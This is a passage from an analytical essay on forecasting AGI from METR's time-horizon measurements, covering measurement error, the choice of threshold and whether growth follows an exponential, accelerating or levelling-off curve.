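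These measures make it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks created the whole acceleration. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because they test many of the same models, mostly on technical tasks with clear right answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

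At METR's rate since 2023, four months is enough for only about one doubling, so a single slow interval could be noise. If the gap keeps widening, a forecaster should use a slower rate for real work. A constant gap would matter less, because it would be an error in the level of capability rather than in its growth rate. Thomas Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, yet METR finds similar exponential growth across domains. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace to the less messy ones.

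### Can poor measurements give a good growth rate?

Kwa defends the growth rate on the grounds that the data cover several orders of magnitude. He writes that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is similar either way. On a line drawn through GPT-2 and o3 alone, that sixfold difference changes the doubling time from 165 days to 203. In a regression, the doubling time changes less because the other models also affect the slope.

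In general, if a measurement at one end of a line is wrong by a factor k, and the line covers n doublings, the slope is wrong by a fraction of about

log2 k / n

A factor-of-two error across the 11.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3 changes the growth rate by about 9%. Errors that grow steadily with task length have a similar effect. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest would overstate the growth rate by about 8%. Random errors matter even less. When Kwa and colleagues added random noise to the human times, their results barely changed.

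This is a good defence of the long-run rate, but it is weaker over shorter windows. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates for those tasks are systematically too high or too low, the error mainly affects the recent models that can complete them, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The January 2026 suite lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more. People had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

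Suppose errors in the long tasks inflated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 1.5 but didn't affect earlier models' horizons. The estimated growth rate from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would be only about 4% too high, but the true doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would be 149 days instead of the estimated 113. If the errors had instead made Opus 4.5's horizon too short by the same factor, the true doubling time would be 91 days.

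METR's estimates of task length could be too high or too low. Overestimating the long tasks would exaggerate recent growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this by capping every task at eight hours, which lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15% and changes older models' horizons less. Some horizons still exceed eight hours, which suggests that the long tasks are not wildly overestimated. However, the cap would not reveal a two-hour task listed as six hours, or a long task that METR has underestimated.

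Estimates of the growth rate could be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. They would finish faster than a typical expert, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the recent growth. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied the human times in other ways but could not test for this without more data from METR. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treats the human times as exactly known because its author lacked the raw data, and warns that this assumption could matter a great deal.

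The estimate of recent growth also depends on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally, and raise its measured horizon more than its general ability. As with the untimed tasks, this would inflate the newest models' horizons and make growth look faster.

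More human timings would help to settle Cunningham's question. If METR's estimates are right, one successful attempt at each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 208 hours of skilled work. Timing the tasks reliably would take several times that, because about half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed and a single success gives only a rough estimate of a task's length. For comparison, the attempts behind the original paper took 2,529 hours in total.

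## Choosing a threshold to stand for AGI

Researchers can measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete and how fast that length has grown, but forecasters have to choose the length that would stand for AGI, because nobody has built an AGI to measure. Published choices run from a month of work to 125 years, and there is a good argument that no finite length is enough.

### From one month to 125 years

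METR's threshold of one month comes partly from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who suggested treating AGI as a matter of degree. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams, give legal opinions and do most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI can found a startup, write an operating system and make scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI beats people at basically everything.

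The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives two reasons for choosing a month. First, according to Ngo, a one-month AGI would already do work of great economic and scientific value. Second, new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. The second reason is loose, since the paper also cites a source that says onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. METR counts a month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock. Counting all 730 hours in a calendar month would raise the threshold by 2.1 doublings.

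METR's version of the threshold is much easier to reach than Ngo's. A system reaches it by completing half of month-long software and research tasks, while Ngo's one-month AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of intellectual work.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a far higher threshold. It predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, guesses that this requires a horizon of 125 years, a figure the AI Futures Project confirmed to a reader. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo is unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data on that existed.

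The table shows how much later an exponential trend reaches each threshold than METR's month. All lengths are in working time.

| Threshold | Doublings beyond one month | Delay at four months per doubling | Delay at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.6 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Ten years | 6.9 | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 125 years | 10.6 | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| No finite length | unlimited | never reached | never reached |

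The true gap between METR's threshold and Lifland's is larger, because METR's one-month threshold is a 50% horizon, while the AI Futures Project uses 80% horizons. A system's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon. Adjusting for this makes the gap about 13 doublings, which would take 4.3 years if each doubling takes four months, or 7.6 years if each takes seven.

Lifland requires a horizon of 125 years for coding alone, while METR thinks a one-month horizon would probably transform society. Lifland's threshold may be higher, despite covering a narrower ability, partly because Lifland and METR differ in how well they expect benchmark results to carry over to real projects. A forecaster who thinks the test tasks are much easier than real work needs a higher threshold to make up for the difference.

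### Why no finite horizon may be enough

METR argues that an AGI that can complete every expert task at least half the time has an infinite 50% horizon, which no exponential ever reaches. An infinite horizon means only that task length no longer limits the system, not that it can do anything.

A simple model, which the AI Futures Project's authors defend in the comments under their post, shows how the horizon could become infinite while everything else stays finite. Suppose a person makes progress on a task at a rate of h units an hour. An AI system works at a slower rate, a, but starts with a lead of L units because it knows so much already. The person catches up after

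t = L / (h − a)

hours, and this is the AI's horizon. If L and h are both 1, the horizon is 2 hours when a is 0.5, 10 hours when a is 0.9, and 100 hours when a is 0.99. Once a reaches 1, the person never catches up.

Whether that happens by a definite date depends on how a approaches h. If a starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, the horizon goes from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. If the gap between a and h halves every year instead, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every year, and never becomes infinite. The argument from infinity therefore implies that the horizon must become infinite if AGI arrives, but it doesn't give a date or show that the growth rate has started to rise.

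A physicist rejected the argument in the same comments. Every AI system is finite, the physicist wrote, so its horizon could rise to 100 years and then 1,000 without becoming infinite, much as chess programs kept improving steadily after they overtook people. The physicist also pointed out that people and AI systems both get less out of each extra hour, so straight lines are the wrong model. The authors agreed about the straight lines but said that curved ones lead to the same conclusion.

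The reader's most useful point was that forecasters can set the threshold for AGI at a finite task length. The reader estimated that a software engineer does at most about ten years of actual engineering in a career, so a system that succeeds on 80% of ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. The authors agreed that keeping the exponential and lowering the threshold was a reasonable alternative.

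That makes the threshold and the shape of the curve hard to choose separately. Switching to a pure exponential delays Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, if everything else in the model stays the same. But he doubts that the required horizon should stay the same, because his reasons for changing the curve would also change how he interprets a long horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing how far growth outpaces an exponential can move the Automated Coder in his model from 2028 to 2049.

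### Whether a finite stand-in works

An obvious finite threshold is the horizon of human experts, measured the same way as an AI system's. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for METR's contractors, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025 and was clearly not AGI. The human figure is too low, partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up on hard tasks and moving on to others.

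Nobody can check whether a system has reached a very long threshold. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour when they compare the costs of AI and human work. At that rate, one human attempt at a one-month task costs about $24,000. Nobody would live long enough to finish a 125-year task, and an attempt would cost $36 million.

It isn't clear what such a task would be. METR's tasks are self-contained, but people who work on something for months usually do it with others. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the system has to interact repeatedly with a person.

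Ngo stops at a year on the grounds that people can almost always split longer projects into parts, even one as long as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. In mathematics, though, finding the right way to split a problem is often the hard part. Ho (2025) argues in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that if splitting work were easy, an AI system that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy. Ho calls this absurd, because the pieces depend on each other and it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

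Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for AI. One commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each might take a person a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought language models would never be able to design the lidar, which requires building new concepts from scratch. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise guess.

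A finite stand-in does let the formula produce a date again, but it is the date of the stand-in. To turn it into a date for AGI, the forecaster has to add the time between the two:

AGI date = crossing date of the stand-in + remaining delay

The exponential gives no information about the delay between reaching the threshold and reaching AGI. One month is a better stand-in for AGI than 125 years, because METR could afford to build some month-long tasks and test whether a system can do them. But one month is also further from AGI, so the remaining delay is likely to be longer and matters more.

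### How much the logarithm protects the date

Defenders of the method can reply that the choice of threshold hardly matters, because the date depends only on the threshold's logarithm. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) makes this argument with a model in which processor performance doubles every 18 months. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so misjudging human intelligence by a factor of ten shifts the date by just under five years, and misjudging it by a factor of 100,000 shifts the date by less than 25 years.

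The defence is even stronger for time horizons because they grow faster. Making the threshold ten times longer delays the crossing by only 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

These delays are small only if forecasters agree on the threshold to within a factor of about ten. A month and 125 years differ by a factor of 1,500. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Kendiukhov cites differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, which would take 57 years of growth to cover at 18 months per doubling.

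The choice of threshold also matters more as AI gets closer to the lowest one. Forecasters could reasonably treat it as a detail when the baseline was a few minutes, but they no longer can. In the o1 example, a one-month horizon was eight doublings away. Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of 12 hours, is 3.8 doublings short of a month, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. A 125-year threshold adds another 3.5 years, almost three times the wait for the one-month threshold.

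Kendiukhov limits the claim to specific assumptions, the most important being that once AI reaches human level, it designs its own successors and growth becomes hyperbolic. At the paper's growth rate, capability then goes from human level to infinity in 2.2 years, so AI reaches every higher threshold within that time. Under exponential growth, each factor of ten takes as long as the last, so raising the threshold can delay the date without limit.

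Some disagreements about the threshold concern which kinds of task AGI must be able to do, rather than how long those tasks are. A system's time horizon on software tasks, however long, doesn't show whether the system can negotiate a contract or decide which research question is worth asking.

### The slowest necessary ability sets the date

AGI requires many abilities at once. If each grows exponentially, with its own baseline Ci, threshold Ci* and doubling time Ti, AGI arrives when the last of them crosses:

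AGI date = the latest of t0 + Ti × log2(Ci*/Ci), over all necessary abilities i

Forecasts from METR's trend use the time horizon for software, one of the abilities AI is best at. Horizons in mathematics are similar, according to Kwa's note for METR, but those for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button, are 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At the same growth rate, visual computer use would reach any given horizon 21 to 27 months after software if the doubling time is four months, or 37 to 47 months after if it is seven.

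In an example Ho gives from May 2025, the best AI system scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. The best software horizon at the time was between one and two hours. Ho expected AI to nearly solve OSWorld by the end of that year, so a large gap on a particular test may close quickly.

The gap between abilities matters more if they improve at different rates. In the comments on Ho's essay, Kwa reported that both horizons and growth rates vary significantly between domains, although he expected tasks closer to real economic work to be harder by a constant factor and to improve at similar rates. Suppose the horizon for software starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon for visual computer use starts 40 to 100 times lower and doubles every seven months. Software would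 reach a one-month horizon in 15 months, and visual computer use would take 5.3 to 6.1 years.

But the thresholds don't all have to be the same length. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Making a cup of coffee doesn't require a month-long horizon, and AGI defined as intellectual work doesn't require making coffee at all. For visual computer use, a few hours may be enough if the system can do the rest of a long project through text and code. A forecaster therefore has to decide which abilities are necessary and how long a task each must handle, and each decision can change the predicted date.

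Requiring several abilities also lowers the probability that AGI arrives by a given year. Suppose AGI needs five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold by 2030. The chance that all five cross by then is about 3% if they are independent and 50% if they always advance together. Abilities have tended to improve together, so the chance is probably well above 3%. But a forecaster who looks only at software assumes the most favourable case, in which the other abilities have crossed their thresholds by the time software does.

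Chess shows how progress in a single activity can mislead people forecasting AGI. Ho describes a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, which converts chess ratings into time horizons. On that scale, computers already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion is speculative, but some researchers once thought that solving chess would be an important step towards AGI. Software is a better guide than chess because it is a much broader activity, but it could mislead forecasters in the same way.

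### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even within software, a month on METR's tasks may not correspond to a month on the job. After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability, that skill at software is not general intelligence, and that engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. He guessed that the model would score below 20% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete jobs people do online.

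His complaint about reliability is the easiest to address, because a forecaster can use the 80% horizon instead. It is harder to determine whether the tasks resemble real work.

Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having outside contractors repeat repairs that METR's staff had made to their own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than they fitted the staff's. If the same ratio held for long tasks, a one-month task on METR's scale would take someone who already knew the code one to four days. Moving the threshold to a month of that person's work would then add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

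The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. Someone new to a project might need two to six months for a job that takes an experienced colleague one month, a difference of only 1 to 2.6 doublings. METR's point about new employees also applies, since a system that can work for a month may be able to learn what it needs as it works. The experiment also has contractor times for only four repairs.

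Real work is also messier than test tasks. On METR's messiness scale, which runs from 0 to 16, the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8%. If that held all the way up the scale, which nobody has tested, moving from an average METR task to a research paper would remove between about half and nearly all of a model's expected success. METR did find that performance improved as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, which is encouraging, but all of those tasks were in the lower half of the scale.

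Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff give to AI. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, or 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. A gap of that size would delay the crossing of the threshold by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about three years if it doubles every seven.

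Part of this gap would be expected from METR's experiment with contractors. Company researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors one and a half to five hours. Dividing Naam's ratios by METR's ratios of 5 to 18 leaves a factor of about two to eight due to other causes. Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimates. He derives horizons of roughly six to nine hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours.

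Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close a fixed gap, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening. That could be true, but company data measure growth poorly because the tasks aren't fixed. If researchers give AI harder work as it improves, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises.

METR had conceded some of this before Naam wrote. Kwa wrote in his note that AI companies can train models on any task a program can score, and already do so on a large scale, so it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't exaggerate how well models do on real work. He added that some sets of tasks may have no meaningful horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although more expensive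 jobs should generally take people longer. METR's November 2026 update includes more open-ended tasks, which should help, but a score on them is still not a record of work done in a company.

A forecaster who sets the threshold in real working time should also measure the starting point on real work. Going from a horizon of 16 minutes to one of 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or 3.1 years at four months per doubling and 5.4 years at seven. These are horizons at an 80% success rate on one company's research work, so the target is stricter than METR's month. The doubling times come from benchmarks because the company data cover too short a period to estimate a growth rate.

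### Different definitions in crowd forecasts

Forecasters who use judgement instead of a formula also give different dates for different definitions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system", which must also show robotic skills. In July 2026 the combined forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second, each from nearly 2,000 people.

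The gap is about four years and two months. On an exponential trend, raising the threshold roughly 6,000-fold would cause that delay if capability doubles every four months, as would raising it 140-fold if capability doubles every seven. But a robotics task isn't a longer software task, so these multiples show only how large the disagreement would be if all of it could be measured on one scale.

Surveys of AI researchers show an even wider gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automating every job would also require companies to adopt the technology, which could explain some of the 69-year gap. Changing how the survey asks about the same milestone can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

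## Whether the data show an exponential or another curve

Two forecasters can agree on the baseline, the threshold and today's growth rate and still predict dates years apart if one expects the growth rate to stay constant and the other expects it to change. An exponential fits METR's data well, but so do curves that speed up and curves that level off. Unless AI is close to a ceiling, the choice of curve changes the predicted date of reaching a one-month time horizon by months and a 125-year horizon by years.

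### When a bending curve reaches the threshold

Suppose first that the growth rate rises or falls steadily. Let g be the yearly change in the rate as a fraction of its starting value, and τ the time since the baseline. The logarithm of capability is then quadratic in time:

ln C = ln C0 + r(τ + ½gτ²)

An exponential would reach the threshold after a wait of τ0 = ln(C*/C0) / r. The quadratic reaches it when τ + ½gτ² equals τ0, which gives

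τ = (√(1 + 2gτ0) − 1) / g ≈ τ0 − ½gτ0²

The correction to the first-order date, ½gτ0², grows with the square of the wait. If the growth rate rises each year by a tenth of its starting value, a one-year wait shortens by 17 days and a 56-month wait by nine months.

If the rate instead falls each year by a tenth of its starting value, the time to reach the threshold lengthens from 56 months to 89. The approximation misses most of that delay, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown should use the exact formula. When 2gτ0 is below −1, the square root has no real value and the curve never reaches the threshold. At that rate of decline, this happens for any threshold that an exponential would take more than five years to reach.

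Another way to describe acceleration is to say that each doubling takes a fraction d less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D, the second takes D(1 − d), the third D(1 − d)², and so on. Adding up n of them gives

time for n doublings = D(1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

If the first doubling takes time D and each later doubling takes a fraction d less time than the one before, n doublings take D(1 − (1 − d)^n)/d. As n grows, (1 − d)^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only D/d. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months. From that starting point, a horizon of one month of work is 3.4 doublings away, and a horizon of 125 years of work is about 14 doublings away.

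| Each doubling takes | Wait for one month | Wait for 125 years | All finite thresholds passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 15 months | 112 months | no such date |
| the same time | 14 months | 56 months | no such date |
| 5% less time | 13 months | 41 months | month 80 |
| 10% less time | 12 months | 31 months | month 40 |
| 20% less time | 11 months | 19 months | month 20 |

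The wait for a one-month horizon differs by only four months between the top and bottom rows, while the wait for a 125-year horizon differs by nearly eight years. If d is 10%, raising the threshold from 125 years to a million years delays the date by no more than nine months. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. When dC/dt = kC², each doubling takes half as long as the last.

More detailed models are just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor, that sets how much faster than exponentially the horizon grows. Thomas Kwa points out in a January 2026 note for METR that changing it alone can move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that METR has little data on it. The infinite-horizon argument doesn't determine its value either.

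Growth could also level off. The logistic curve comes from the equation dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K), where K is the ceiling. When capability is 1% of the ceiling, it grows 99% as fast as an exponential would. At half the ceiling, it grows half as fast. Solving for the threshold gives

crossing date = t0 + T × [log2(C*/C0) + log2((K − C0)/(K − C*))]

The first logarithm gives the exponential's date, and the second gives the delay caused by the ceiling. If the baseline is far below the ceiling, a ceiling of ten times the threshold delays the crossing by only 0.15 doubling times, a ceiling of twice the threshold by one, and a ceiling 10% above the threshold by about three and a half. If the ceiling is at or below the threshold, the curve never crosses it.

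A ceiling is also hard to detect early. If the ceiling were 100 times today's capability, then after five doubling times an exponential would reach 32 times today's level and the logistic curve about 24 times. METR's error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so they could hide this difference. After seven doubling times, the exponential would reach 128 times today's level and the logistic curve about 56 times. The slowdown would be easy to see by then, but capability would already be more than halfway to the ceiling.

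### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, uses item-response theory and assumes that the models' ability follows a chosen curve over time. It compares a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, with a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

All four curves fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart. Moss scored each curve by how well it predicted individual results left out of the fit, and the total scores differed by at most about six points.

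| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
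| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Using the quadratic instead of the straight line makes the one-month date ten months earlier and the 125-year date 31 months earlier. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were the right one, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

These dates are later than they would be under METR's definition of a month, which is 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027 and 730 hours, a full calendar month, in June 2028. Moss therefore seems to count calendar hours. Using working hours would make his exponential dates about nine months earlier without changing the gap between the two thresholds.

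Requiring higher reliability changes the forecast less than the shape of the curve does here. Moss also calculated when AI will succeed 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of each length. On the straight line, the 80% requirement delays the date for 125-year tasks by 25 months, to August 2034.

The power law allowed growth to speed up or slow down, and the fitted curve speeds up. Moss concludes that, under that model at least, the data don't support growth slower than exponential. Yet the curve with a ceiling fits about as well, because an S-curve also accelerates in its first half and can match a recent speed-up before levelling off. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data didn't change his estimate of that date from the one his starting assumptions gave.

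Kwa objected in the comments that Moss had left out the oldest models. METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa guessed that only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted the curves. Their scores moved closer together, to within about three points, so the longer record did not narrow the choice as Kwa had expected.

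The refit revealed a different problem. The trend has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and no single smooth curve fits it well. A straight line that changes slope once might fit better. Moss had considered one with a break around o1 but didn't fit it to the full data because each run takes a long time.

His scoring method also limits what a tie between curves can show. It tests how well a curve predicts a missing result for a model whose other results are in the data, which is much easier than predicting results for a model nobody has built. Curves that tie on this test may still give very different forecasts for future models.

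### Testing the curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to early data, predicted the later data, then repeated this with one more observation added each time. For METR's time horizons, the first fit used models released up to January 2024. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

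Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit best for the logarithm of METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On this account, horizons have followed two exponentials with different growth rates, which would explain the kink in Moss's refit.

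Several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as a one-time increase in the growth rate, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the rate precisely. If reasoning models raised the growth rate once, a forecaster should date AGI by extending the new line at its constant slope. But if growth is accelerating smoothly, the slope will keep rising, and distant thresholds will be reached much sooner than that line would suggest.

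Six months is too short to distinguish an exponential from a curve whose growth rate changes gradually. Suppose two curves start with a four-month doubling time, but on one of them each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. That curve is only 3% above the exponential after six months, yet it reaches infinity after 40 months. The test can identify a curve with the wrong current slope, but it can barely detect a gradual change in slope.

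Epoch's comparison of eight curves was also poorly suited to finding a plateau. None of the curves had a ceiling, and Epoch required the quadratic and power-law curves to accelerate or stay straight. Only the fits made of separate straight lines could slow down.

On a fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, Epoch found no acceleration, and a single straight line fit the data best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of slope. Still, the two-line pattern may occur mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

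### A plateau that came too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that the slowdown had already started. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer hours each month, was 6 June 2025.

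A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models on either side of the fitted inflection date were o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, with 137 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models, although METR had already put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in January.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of a sigmoid with METR's exponential favours the sigmoid. They fitted their sigmoid to the horizon in minutes and judged both curves by their errors in minutes. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Measured in minutes, the sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

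When errors are measured in minutes, the early models have little effect on the fit. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 60, but it would be penalized about as much as one that missed GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by two minutes. The sigmoid can therefore fit poorly over most of the years in which growth looked exponential and still score well by matching a handful of models from 2024 and 2025, whose horizons in minutes rose roughly in a straight line. It also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

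On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve flattens even before its inflection point, where its percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value. Its doubling times therefore lengthen, but METR's became shorter over the same years.

Later models went well past the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of 12 hours. METR had changed its task suite by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at six or seven hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule out the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, does rule it out, because its interval starts at 8.5 hours.

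METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Extended from o1 with a doubling time of 207 days, it gives a time horizon of about 2.7 hours for February 2026. The faster doubling time since 2023, about 130 days, gives just over six hours, which is at least inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model to explain the plateau. It treats capability as the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's plot ended with Mythos in May, so it includes no models from the period of the predicted plateau. But by then horizons were already several times higher than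 either forecast.

The paper supports this model with a theorem about a product of several S-curves whose inflection points come at regular intervals. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. The theorem is a useful account of how progress could stall, but it doesn't describe METR's data well, because its percentage growth rate never rises, whereas horizons grew faster after reasoning models arrived. If new technologies keep arriving, the product can go on growing exponentially. The paper leaves open whether AI will get another advance as large as reasoning.

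The failed ceiling does not refute everything the paper claims. The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a later version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has a firmer title but repeats the aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Results from later models ruled out a ceiling of a few hours but not one of a few years, because a curve with that higher ceiling would still look exponential today.

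Scott Alexander is less forgiving in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which puts the curve at the top of a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would soon stall. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but he objects that people tend to place the end in the present without evidence about what will cause it.

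He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a plateau that did happen. The record rose through several generations of engine, each taking over when the last reached its limits, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer and an economist could have predicted this, but probably not someone who only fitted curves to the record.

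### What a good fit to the past proves

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fits METR's data very well with only two parameters. Its R² is at least 0.96 whichever version of the data and method they use, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbolic curve both fit poorly. Because they had only 12 leading models, they expected more flexible curves to fit noise in the past data and make worse predictions. They write that without any sign of the trend levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

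Their caution about flexible curves is sensible, but a high R² is weaker evidence for a constant growth rate than it sounds. If capability doubles 12 times, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of capability is the wrong shape but still has an R² of 0.97 on noiseless data. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, R² is 0.98. In the table of waits above, the accelerating curve reaches a 125-year horizon after 31 months and the slowing curve after 112 months.

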